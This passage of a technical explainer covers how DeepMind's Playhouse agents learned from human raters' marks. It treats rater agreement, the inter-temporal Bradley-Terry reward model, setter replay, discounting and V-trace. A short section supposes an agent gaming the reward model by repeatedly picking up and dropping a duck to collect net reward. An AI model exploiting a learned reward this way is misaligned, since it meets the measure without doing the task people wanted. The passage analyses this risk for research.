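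A *correction* shows the agent a better way to act, but someone has to be there while it acts and be able to control its body. Corrections are worth giving only if the agent already does most things right. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people could correct just part of what a physical robot had learned by standard imitation methods. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from doing the task correctly that they chose to demonstrate the whole task again. Someone correcting an untrained Playhouse agent would likewise have ended up controlling it for the entire episode.

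### Letting people choose the moment

People may give better feedback when they can choose which moments to judge. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with 44 people in virtual reality. The participants sorted objects into crates while a humanoid robot fetched and carried, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance from others. One group gave feedback whenever they liked. The other group got a prompt after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

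People who were prompted for feedback gave it more often than people who gave it on their own initiative, 9.2 times on average against 5.2, with no clear difference in workload. But 93% of the prompted feedback was positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted feedback. The unprompted feedback also matched much more closely how safe people later said they had felt. This suggests that people give more useful feedback when they can respond to an incident straight away than when they have to wait for a question.

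The comparison wasn't entirely fair to prompts, because they appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs up. Voluntary feedback also depends on people bothering to give it, and four of the 48 people who completed the experiment gave no feedback. The researchers left them out of the analysis.

Playhouse raters had the same freedom to choose, and they could also rewind. A missing mark is harder to interpret, however. A rater who does not mark the moment when the solver picks up the duck may have thought it too minor or may have missed it.

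### How far raters disagree

Playhouse episodes had an average of 1.2 raters each, so most had only one. With a single rater, it is impossible to tell whether an unusual mark is a mistake, reflects an unusually strict standard, or is one that other raters would also give. DeepMind reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures in a separate test, and attributed 41 of the failures to rater mistakes, strictness or ambiguous answers.

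An average of 1.2 raters per episode could still leave enough overlap to measure disagreement across the dataset. If no episode had more than two raters, about 73,000 episodes had two. The researchers published one example with six raters, and if every episode with more than one rater had six, there would still be about 14,600 of them. That is plenty for a good estimate of disagreement, provided the researchers picked those episodes at random, but their paper does not give one.

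*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, needed a second rating for only some runs to check its human judgements. A second person independently judged 30% of the runs by three agents, a sample that covered every category of task. The two raters agreed on success or failure in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases for the three agents.

Raw percentages like these can be misleading, because two people who both say "fail" nearly every time will agree a lot by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

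$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed if each had assigned passes and failures at random while keeping their own proportions of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agent with 98.6% agreement had a kappa of 0.86, slightly lower than the 0.88 for the agent with 97.7% agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement for the first agent and 81% for the second.

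In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people judged whether each of 931 runs by agents operating phones had succeeded, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. About half the runs succeeded, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.77.

Agreement among raters appears similar in the Playroom verdicts of 2020. On episodes with human solvers, an individual rater's verdict matched the majority's 92% of the time, or 88% when successes and failures are weighted equally. These figures slightly overstate agreement because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Three people guessing at random would each match their majority 75% of the time.

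People therefore agree about nine times in ten on whether an agent succeeded. They probably agree less on marks, because they can differ over which moments to mark as well as over whether the solver did well.

It also helps to record who gave each judgement. In *VABench* (2026), three people assessed each episode, but the saved data include only how many said yes. These counts were enough to measure overall agreement, but not to tell whether one person was consistently harsher than the others.

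Using one rater for most episodes may still have been a sensible use of the raters' time. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. With one rater per episode, the same effort could cover three times as many episodes, and a model trained on all of them would average out many of the random mistakes. It would still learn any standard the raters share, such as failing a row of potted plants because some are lying on their sides, and more judgements from the same raters would only reinforce that standard.

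It therefore matters who the raters are. For the Playroom research, DeepMind recruited contractors through Google's internal labelling platform and paid them a fixed hourly rate. The 2022 paper does not say who its raters were or how many took part. Graduate students were the raters in the computer and phone studies. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback and found that ten had fewer than 25 participants. Even in the larger studies, the participants were not representative of the robots' intended users.

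## How marks become a reward model

DeepMind's raters placed a mark about once every 21 seconds of play, and each mark recorded only that something had gone well or badly. To turn these marks into a reward for every step, the researchers trained a network to output the utility $U$ of an episode up to any moment. They adapted a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons.

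### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices between pairs of items into a score for each item. It assumes that every item has a utility and that people usually, but not always, choose the item with the higher one. The probability that someone prefers A to B is

$$
P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(U(A) - U(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}
$$

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. You can also estimate the difference from people's choices. If they choose A nine times out of ten, the best estimate is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2.

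Only the differences between utilities matter, so adding 100 to every utility would change nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win.

To train a network on people's choices, you give each choice the loss

$$
L = -\ln \sigma\big(U(\text{chosen}) - U(\text{rejected})\big)
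$$

If the network gave the chosen item a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31. If it gave that item a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the weights more.

Some patterns of choices don't fit any set of utilities. People might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example because they look at something different in each pair. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward learned from comparisons may depend on whether one consistent score can represent those comparisons.

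### Comparing short clips

Christiano and colleagues used the model on clips of one to two seconds. Their network gives a reward $\hat{r}$ to each step, and the utility of a clip is the sum over its steps:

$$
U(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \hat{r}(o_t, a_t)
$$

People don't have to score individual steps. If a simulated robot falls over in many rejected clips and stays upright in the chosen ones, the network can fit those choices by giving low rewards to the steps where the robot falls.

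The agent practised continually to increase its predicted reward. Meanwhile, software picked pairs of clips from its practice and showed them to a person, who chose the better one, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". The reward network trained on the answers as they came in. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers threw out the "can't tell" answers.

People sometimes click the wrong button when one clip is obviously better. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability of an answer was always at least 5%. One wrong click could therefore add at most $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$ to the loss, however large the difference in utility.

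They also trained several reward networks, usually three, and averaged their outputs. The software favoured pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed, since people's answers about those pairs seemed likely to be the most informative. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
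| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often worse than training on the game's score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg, by a two-legged robot | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

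The robot tasks and the games have built-in scores, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check its performance. The results with human feedback come from a single run of each task, so some of the differences may be due to luck. The researchers made the comparisons themselves for two of the eight robot tasks and for the last three rows of the table.

Human judgement sometimes worked better than the built-in score. *Enduro* is hard to learn from its score because an agent moving at random seldom overtakes anyone. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score by a standard method. But in *Qbert*, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

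The researchers also tested whether comparisons were better than scores. They trained some reward networks on the true total reward of each clip, which is more information than any person could give. On the robot tasks, these networks did much worse than networks trained on comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than whether they were positive or negative.

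Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers put the cost for one Atari game at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing. But the comparisons had to continue during training. In *Pong*, when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any.

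### Why Playhouse episodes are harder to compare

People could compare Christiano and colleagues' clips even though the two clips in a pair usually began in different situations. But both clips showed the same task, and the contractors had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip. A contractor watching *Pong* just had to notice whether a ball went past a paddle.

Two free-form Playhouse episodes have no shared task, and *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens choosing between them to comparing an apple with an orange. Even if raters could agree on which episode was better, their single choice would cover ten minutes of play and wouldn't show which of the solver's actions it was based on.

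### Comparing moments of one episode

DeepMind's researchers kept the Bradley-Terry formula but used it to compare an episode up to one moment with the same episode up to a later moment. They called this the *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* (IBT) model, after "inter-temporal choice", the economics term for a choice between outcomes at different times.

Let $x_{0:t}$ be everything the solver has seen and read up to time $t$. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$, let $u_1 = U(x_{0:t_1})$ and $u_2 = U(x_{0:t_2})$. The researchers treat a rater's positive mark between the two moments as a preference for the later one. The Bradley-Terry probability of that preference is $\sigma(u_2 - u_1)$, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(u_2 - u_1)$. A negative mark means a preference for the earlier moment, so the loss becomes $-\ln\sigma(u_1 - u_2)$.

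The training algorithm goes through every pair of moments in an episode and applies the rule that fits:

$$
L(t_1, t_2) =
\begin{cases}
-\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{only positive marks between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \\
-\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{only negative marks} \\
C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{no marks} \\
0 & \text{marks of both signs}
\end{cases}
$$

When raters left no marks between two moments, the loss penalises any change in utility between them, up or down. The constant $C$ sets the weight of this penalty, and the paper does not give its value. The penalty keeps $U$ level while the solver walks down a corridor, and makes it change around the moments that raters marked. A missing mark therefore counts as evidence that nothing changed. If a rater overlooked the solver picking up the duck, the loss still penalises a change in $U$ at that moment.

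The algorithm ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. If the solver picks up the right duck and then knocks over a lamp, for example, the marks do not show whether it is better off than when it started.

(These rules follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text leaves out the usual minus sign and also subtracts the utilities in the opposite order. Minimising it as printed would still move $U$ in the right direction, but the loss would have no lower limit. Adding only the minus sign would reverse the direction of training.)

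The raters only marked events as progress or mistakes, and the researchers interpreted those marks as preferences for one moment over another. This interpretation is reasonable, since a solver that has just done something useful is normally in a better position than before.

The training never compares moments from different episodes, so a moment with a utility of 3 in one episode is not necessarily better than a moment with a utility of 2 in another. Adding 5 to every utility in one episode would not change any of the losses. This doesn't matter for training the agent, because its reward at each step is the change in $U$.

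$U$ is more like a running total than a percentage of a task completed. A Playhouse episode contains several instructions, and nothing in the loss resets the utility when a new one arrives, so $U$ can keep rising as the solver completes one instruction after another.

### A worked example

Suppose the setter asks for an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. The solver picks up the duck, and a rater gives this a positive mark. It carries the duck to the bedroom without getting any marks, then drops it on the floor, and the rater gives this a negative mark. Take four moments, with utilities invented for the example:

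| Moment | What has happened | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The setter has given the instruction | 0.0 |
| 1 | The solver has picked up the duck | 1.2 |
| 2 | The solver has reached the shelf | 1.5 |
| 3 | The solver has dropped the duck | 0.5 |

Four moments make six pairs:

| Pair | Marks in between | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Positive | $-\ln\sigma(1.2 - 0.0)$ | 0.26 |
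| 0 and 2 | Positive | $-\ln\sigma(1.5 - 0.0)$ | 0.20 |
| 0 and 3 | Both signs | Ignored | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | None | $C \times (1.5 - 1.2)^2$ | $0.09\,C$ |
| 1 and 3 | Negative | $-\ln\sigma(1.2 - 0.5)$ | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | Negative | $-\ln\sigma(1.5 - 0.5)$ | 0.31 |

The total is $1.18 + 0.09\,C$. The utilities already move in the right direction at both marks, so the losses there are fairly small. If $U$ had *fallen* by 1.2 when the solver picked up the duck, the loss for that pair would have been 1.46, and its effect on the weights would have been more than three times as strong.

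Reaching the shelf with the duck is useful, so the rise in utility from 1.2 to 1.5 seems sensible. Training still penalizes the model for it because the rater did not mark it. If other raters usually mark this kind of moment as progress, training on those episodes raises the utility again.

The raters' consistency also affects the size of each change in $U$. If they mark a kind of event positive 90% of the time and negative 10%, the loss on pairs of moments around that event is lowest when $U$ rises by 2.2. If they mark it positive only 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when $U$ rises by 0.4. A big rise in utility can therefore mean that raters almost always approve of an event, even if the event isn't very important.

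### The network and its training data

The reward model has the same parts as the agent, including its memory. It needs the memory because a picture of a duck on a shelf looks the same whether the setter asked for a duck or a boat. The researchers added a small output network that turns the contents of memory into the single number $U$.

The reward model started from the BC agent's weights. That agent could already connect words like "orange duck" with what it saw, so the reward model did not have to learn this from the marks alone.

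The researchers also continued to train the reward model on two of the agent's earlier tasks: *behavioural cloning* on human-human episodes, and the *contrastive* task of telling whether images and words came from the same episode. These two losses had the same weight as the IBT loss. Behavioural cloning is relevant to a reward model because predicting what a competent person will do next depends on what the setter asked for and how much of it is done, and judging behaviour depends on the same information. The researchers found that training on the two tasks helped, but gave no figures.

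They also made up examples of bad behaviour. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they created a negative example in one of two ways:

- They replaced the setter's instruction with one from another episode. A solver that had correctly fetched a duck might now appear to be answering a request to count the chairs.
- They replaced something the solver said with an utterance from another episode, so that the answer to a question about a rocket might become "three beds".

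Without such examples, a reward model could do fairly well by rewarding anything that looks purposeful, such as picking up an object and putting it down carefully. Swapping the instruction makes the same behaviour wrong, so the model has to use the instruction to score it correctly.

However, most swapped instructions are easy to spot. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that changing the instruction teaches a model to tell tasks apart, whereas a robot that puts an object in the wrong place is attempting the right task and gets one detail wrong. To learn about mistakes such as putting a duck on the wrong shelf, DeepMind's model had to rely on the human-agent episodes, where raters had marked the agent's real errors.

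The researchers checked the trained model on episodes it had not seen. In one, the setter asked for a row of yellow fruits. The reward rose when the solver picked up a yellow fruit and when it put the fruit down, and fell when it grabbed a red one, in line with the raters' marks. In another, the researchers replaced the solver's correct answers with wrong ones, and the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible wrong answers than for nonsense. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often the model agrees with raters.

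### Predicting the marks directly

In a simpler approach, the researchers trained a network to predict the marks themselves. They used an *autoregressive* model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. At every step, the model estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. During agent training, software drew one of these outcomes according to its probability and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0, respectively. The rest of the network, the auxiliary losses and the made-up negatives stayed the same.

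Agents trained on these rewards did better than the BC agent, but significantly worse than agents trained with the IBT model. The comparison used a scripted probe task (placing one object next to another) and the Standardised Test Suite, in which people judge recordings of agents continuing from fixed situations.

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but timing may account for much of it. Fourteen marks in five minutes cover only about 1% of the agent's observations, and raters don't click at exactly the right instant. If a rater clicks half a second late, the autoregressive model is trained to predict a mark at the wrong step, but almost all the IBT model's pairs of moments on either side of that mark stay the same.

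The autoregressive model's inputs also changed after training. Instead of the rater's real previous mark, it received its own last output at each step, so one mistaken mark could affect the next. Its rewards were random draws, so the same behaviour could earn 1 on one attempt and 0 on another, whereas the IBT model gives the same number every time.

### Could marks make an agent short-sighted?

The researchers' main worry about the method is that marks are local. Raters find it easier to judge what has just happened than to work out its effect several minutes later, and the method treats every mark as equally important. The researchers feared that an agent could therefore learn to avoid an action that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

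If the setter wants a duck in a box that is already full of books, the solver has to take out a book first. But the raters' guidelines list picking up the wrong object as an example of a mistake, and in most episodes it is one. A reward model trained on those episodes might penalise the solver for reaching into the box for a book, and the agent might learn to stand still holding the duck instead of finishing the task.

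The raters could prevent some of this. The guidelines defined progress as anything that brings the solver closer to completing the instruction, so taking out the book deserves a positive mark. Raters could also watch the rest of the recording and go back to place the mark. The problem arises when they don't go back, or when the benefit comes so much later that they don't connect it to the earlier action.

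The algorithm makes the problem worse by ignoring any pair of moments with both a positive and a negative mark between them. $U$ depends on the whole episode so far, so it can in principle reflect long-term consequences, but longer intervals are more likely to contain both kinds of mark and be ignored. In an episode where the solver keeps making mistakes and correcting them, most of the training therefore comes from short intervals.

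Another problem is that marks don't record how important an event is. Picking up the duck and putting it on the shelf each earn one positive mark, though the setter only cares about the shelf. The marks also don't count equally, because the loss adds up pairs of moments. A mark with 10 unmarked moments on each side separates 100 pairs, while one with 50 on each side separates 2,500. A mark in a quiet part of the episode can therefore have more influence than one in a busy part, regardless of how important the event was.

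As a remedy, DeepMind proposes collecting judgements of long interactions and training the reward model on those too. Replacing marks with one verdict per episode would give about a fourteenth as many judgements, and the model would have to learn which events in each recording led to the verdict. The researchers acknowledge that feedback would become scarce. A compromise would be to use marks for most of the training and add some verdicts on whole instructions, but they did not test this.

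### Newer models of task progress

Robotics researchers have since built many models that evaluate how a task is going, usually starting from a pretrained vision-language model. Liang and colleagues reviewed 114 robotic reward models and sorted them by what their outputs mean. The IBT model resembles those that learn a utility from comparisons. The other approaches differ mainly in where their labels come from.

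| Model | What it learns from | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| IBT | Raters' marks | A utility whose changes within an episode matter |
| ReWiND | The order of frames in demonstrations, plus rewound videos | Progress through the task |
| RynnValue | Timestamps | Seconds left until the task is finished |
| Robo-Dopamine | Key moments labelled by people | The change between two moments, from −1 to 1 |
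| ARM | People's labels for pairs of moments | Whether the robot is progressing, regressing or stagnant |
| RECAP | The returns from recorded attempts | The return to expect if the same policy carries on |

Labels based on time are popular because software can produce them without anybody watching the demonstration. Later frames in a successful demonstration are generally closer to the goal, so the software can label the halfway point as 50%. But real progress is uneven. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot may spend a long time lining something up and then complete a major step all at once, and that a model also has to distinguish slow, careful work from no progress.

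Successful demonstrations also contain few setbacks. ReWiND creates some by playing videos backwards, so that progress goes down. Liang and colleagues observe that real setbacks happen forwards in time. A rewound video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf shows the cup going back into the gripper and the arm retreating, whereas a cup that slips out of the gripper falls on the floor.

The newer model closest to IBT is probably the one in *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to judge a robot folding towels. People looked at two moments from a recording and said whether the robot had progressed, regressed or stagnated in between. Letting them answer "stagnant" avoids the ambiguity of a missing mark.

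ARM predicts one of these three labels for each interval, similar to how DeepMind's autoregressive model predicts marks. It then adds up the predictions to get a progress curve. A separate output estimates whether the task is finished, which fixes the end of the curve at 100%. Equal weighting could be a problem here too, because every progressing interval has the same label, whether the robot has smoothed out a crease or put the folded towel in its box.

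Mao and colleagues used the curve to decide how much the robot should imitate each segment of the recordings. In behavioural cloning, they gave a high weight to segments with big gains and a weight close to zero to segments where things went wrong. The robot succeeded in 99.4% of attempts at an eight-stage task, from pulling one towel out of a pile to putting it away. Their dataset had 972 episodes, far fewer than the Playhouse, but they all covered a single task. The success rate also depends on the demonstrations and the policy, so it isn't a direct measure of how well ARM judges progress.

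*Event2Reward* (2026) combines time-based labels with relations between moments in the same recording. The model's main output is a progress score from 0 to 1. During training, an additional output predicts whether progress has risen, stayed the same or fallen over the last few frames, which should make the model more sensitive to setbacks.

Models still can't reliably detect setbacks, when a robot loses progress on a task. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose AI models, on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and none detected setbacks reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best, caught 36% of the setbacks when it compared two images at a time, and only about a third of the setbacks it reported were real. A version of Robo-Dopamine caught 52%, but only 16% of the setbacks it reported were real.

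Overall accuracy does not show this weakness. The published figures imply that about 90% of the changes in the test were improvements, so a program that always answered "progress" would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The evaluators had particular trouble with objects in the wrong place. Putting something carefully in the wrong box, unlike dropping it, looks like success unless you check the instruction. In another video, a robot that was supposed to put books back on a shelf knocked the whole shelf over. Of the nine evaluators whose scores the researchers plotted, five then lowered their scores and two raised them.

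Some of the same evaluators were much better at judging finished attempts. When asked which of several attempts at a task had got furthest, the best evaluators were right at least three-quarters of the time. That makes them useful for choosing which recordings to learn from, but an agent that gets a reward at every step, like the one in the Playhouse, needs a model that can also recognise setbacks as they happen.

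The test did not include an IBT model, so there is no direct comparison. IBT should have an advantage with setbacks, because its training data contain real mistakes that people marked as mistakes. But those marks come from one simulated house, and collecting millions of them for physical robots would take far longer.

Neither IBT nor the evaluators in the test can indicate that too little is visible to judge. Nearly all the evaluators became less accurate when the important part of the scene was hidden from the camera, and most of those that compared two images still reported progress when the task was completely out of view. DeepMind's reward model receives only the solver's view, and it must still output a number if the solver turns away just as the duck falls off the shelf.

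## Training the agent against the reward model

Once the reward model was finished, it could score the agent's practice, but the agent still needed someone to give it instructions. People had done this live in the human-agent episodes. According to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they couldn't easily do it during reinforcement learning because most existing algorithms need too much practice and are too unstable. An update can make the agent worse for anyone interacting with it at the time.

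Each update to the network used 96 stretches of play of 50 steps each. If the agent took in 3.75 observations a second, as MIA did, each update used about 21 minutes of play, and 100,000 updates would use about four years. Much of this play happens at the same time. In the Playroom research described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, 2,000 programs each ran four practice rooms at once, so putting a live setter in every room would have required 8,000 people.

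The researchers mostly used *setter replay*, a method they had introduced in the Playroom. One alternative was *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recordings without acting, but this would have required recording people playing with agents on a vast scale.

### Setter replay

Each practice episode works like this:

1. The software picks a recorded episode and restores the Playhouse to its starting arrangement, with the same rooms, furniture and objects.
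2. It replays the human setter's actions step by step. The setter walks the same route and types the same words at the same moments.
3. The agent plays the solver and acts freely, whatever the original solver did.
4. The reward model scores the new episode as it unfolds, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy.

The agent can attempt the same recorded request many times and do something different each time, without anyone having to ask again.

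In the half of the Playroom practice without setter replay, a second copy of the agent played the setter. Early in training, this copy often gave instructions that were wrong or impossible to carry out, whereas the replayed human instructions at least referred to things that existed. The researchers found setter replay helpful but not crucial at that stage.

The first limitation of replaying the setter is that it cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks "The white or the red one?", the reward model may well treat the question as progress, since raters were told to do so, but nobody answers. The agent can therefore learn to ask a question without practising how to use the reply. The setter's timing is also fixed. People gave the next instruction when they saw that the solver was ready, so a replayed setter moves on when the *original* solver was ready. An agent that takes longer to find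 an object may hear the next instruction while it is still looking.

The second limitation is that the agent can only practise tasks that somebody set in a recording. That still gives it varied practice, because setters worded their requests in hundreds of thousands of ways. The agent also earned about as much reward on episodes held back from training as on those it had practised, so it had not simply memorised the practice episodes. But the held-back episodes came from the same kind of house and the same kinds of request, so they don't test how the agent would handle a new kind of task.

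Setter replay also depends on a simulator that can restore a room exactly. The researchers thought it would be impractical for a real robot.

### The reward for each step

The researchers wanted the agent to raise the utility between the start and the end of an episode. They therefore rewarded each step with the change in utility:

$$
r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)
$$

$U(x_t)$ is the utility of the episode up to time $t$, or $U_t$ for short. If you add up the rewards of a whole episode, every utility except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

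$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (U_1 - U_0) + (U_2 - U_1) + \dots + (U_T - U_{T-1}) = U_T - U_0
$$

If picking up the right duck raises the utility by 1.2 and dropping it lowers the utility by 1.2, an agent that picks up the duck and drops it ten times gains nothing. An agent that got a point for every pickup and lost nothing for dropping the duck could keep collecting points until the episode ended.

This protection works only if the utility returns to its old value. Because $U$ depends on the whole episode so far, not just on where the duck is now, the reward model could learn to raise it by 1.2 for each pickup and lower it by only 0.7 for each drop, so the agent would gain 0.5 each round. The IBT loss doesn't directly prevent this, because it ignores pairs of moments with both a positive and a negative mark between them, which are the pairs that would show whether the two changes cancel.

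### Why the agent prefers to succeed early

Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. DeepMind used $\gamma = 0.96$, so a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. At 3.75 steps a second, 17 steps take about four and a half seconds.

With discounting, the utilities no longer cancel completely. DeepMind's paper gives only the undiscounted total, and the following derivation is original, not taken from any source. Start by splitting the discounted sum in two:

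$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (U_{t+1} - U_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} U_t - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t U_t
$$

Each utility between the first and the last now appears with a weight of $\gamma^{t-1} - \gamma^t = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. That gives

$$
-U_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U_t + \gamma^{T-1}U_T
$$

A five-minute episode has about 1,125 steps, which makes the last term vanishingly small at the start. For a long episode, the total is therefore

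$$
-U_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}U_t
$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of all future utilities, with the most weight on the nearest ones. The agent can't change $U_0$, which has already happened. To get a high total, it has to reach a high utility soon and stay there.

If two solvers both raise the utility from 0 to 3 in a single jump, one at step 10 and the other at step 50, both earn 3 without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.96$, the first earns 2.08 and the second 0.41.

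Discounting also changes the result for the duck. An agent that repeatedly holds it for ten steps and then drops it for ten now earns 0.72, because the gains come slightly before the losses. An agent that picks it up and keeps holding it still does better, earning the full 1.2.

The disadvantage is that distant rewards count for very little. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that people spent an average of 39 seconds on each Playhouse instruction. At the start of a task that long, a reward at the end counts for about 0.3% of its value. The agent can still learn such tasks because raters also marked intermediate steps, so it rarely goes 39 seconds without a reward.

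This could make the agent even more short-sighted than the marks do. In the earlier example, the box is too full of books for a duck to fit. Suppose the reward model lowers the utility by 1 when the solver takes out a book and raises it by 3 when the duck goes in 20 seconds later. Without discounting, the agent gains 2. With discounting, the 3 is worth only 0.14, so the agent does better by leaving the book alone. The duck would have to go in within about seven seconds for the discounted gain to exceed the loss.

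The Playroom agent had an even shorter time horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 15 actions a second, a reward half a second away counted for less than half as much as an immediate one. Its rewards came from a discriminator that scored about one second of play at a time, so a longer horizon may have been less important.

### Learning from slightly old practice

DeepMind divided the work between *actors*, programs that run the simulator and let the agent play, and a *learner* that updates the network. Each actor copies the latest policy, plays for a while and sends the result to the learner. By the time the learner uses that result, its policy may be several updates ahead of the one the actor used.

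This matters because the old policy may have followed a good action with a bad one. If it often dropped the duck after picking it up, recordings of its behavior make picking up the duck look less useful than it is for an agent that has since learned not to drop it.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced a correction called V-trace for this delay. It uses a *value function* $V(x_t)$, an extra output of the agent's network that predicts the discounted reward still to come. For a stretch of $n$ steps starting at time $s$, V-trace calculates a better estimate of that value:

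$$
v_s = V(x_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} \gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1} c_i\Big)\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)\big)
$$

The last bracket is the surprise at step $t$, meaning how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted. The weights $\rho_t$ and $c_i$ adjust for the change in policy:

$$
\rho_t = \min\Big(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}\Big), \qquad
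c_i = \min\Big(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\Big)
$$

$\mu$ is the old policy that chose the actions, and $\pi$ is the current one. If the old policy chose an action 40% of the time and the current one would choose it 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.25, and the surprise at that step counts for a quarter as much. If the old policy chose it 1% of the time and the current one would choose it 50% of the time, the ratio is 50. Multiplying several ratios that large would let a few rare events outweigh everything else, so the method caps the ratios at $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$.

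Lowering $\bar c$ changes only how fast the value function learns, while lowering $\bar\rho$ makes it learn the values of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. If the two policies are the same and both caps are at least 1, all the weights equal 1 and V-trace becomes an ordinary sum of the next $n$ rewards plus the predicted value of what follows.

The learner then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

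$$
\rho_s\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_s \mid x_s)\,\big(r_s + \gamma v_{s+1} - V(x_s)\big)
$$

This makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. Suppose the value function predicts 0.5, the agent picks up the right duck for a reward of 1.2, and the estimated value afterwards is 0.6. The bracket is $1.2 + 0.96 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 1.28$, so picking up the duck becomes more likely. Subtracting the prediction keeps an action from getting credit just because the agent was already in a promising position.

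### Continuing to imitate

The BC+RL agent started with the BC agent's weights and kept training on human recordings while it practised. Every batch contained 96 stretches of human-human play and 96 stretches of the agent's own practice, with different losses for each. The published weights add up to this total loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}_{\text{move}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}_{\text{lang}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{CR}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}_{\text{move}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{RL}}_{\text{lang}} + \mathcal{L}^{V} + 0.001\,D_{\text{KL}}
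$$

| Part of the loss | Weight | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's movements | 1 | Forgetting skills that the reward model seldom rewards, or moving in ways no person would |
| Imitating people's words | 5 | Losing the ability to speak sensibly, since people type far less often than they move |
| Matching images with words | 1 | Losing the connection between "duck" and the sight of a duck |
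| Reinforcement learning on movements | 0.5 | Copying people's clumsiness and mistakes |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 0.1 | Giving answers that sound human but are wrong |
| Training the value function | 1 | Crediting an action for a good position the agent was already in |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | Speaking much more or less often than the BC agent |

Reinforcement learning has half the weight of imitation for movements and a fiftieth for words. This may be one reason feedback later improved the agent's actions more than its answers, though the weights don't directly show how much each loss matters, because the losses differ in size.

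The *KL divergence* in the last row measures how far the current policy has moved from the BC agent's:

$$
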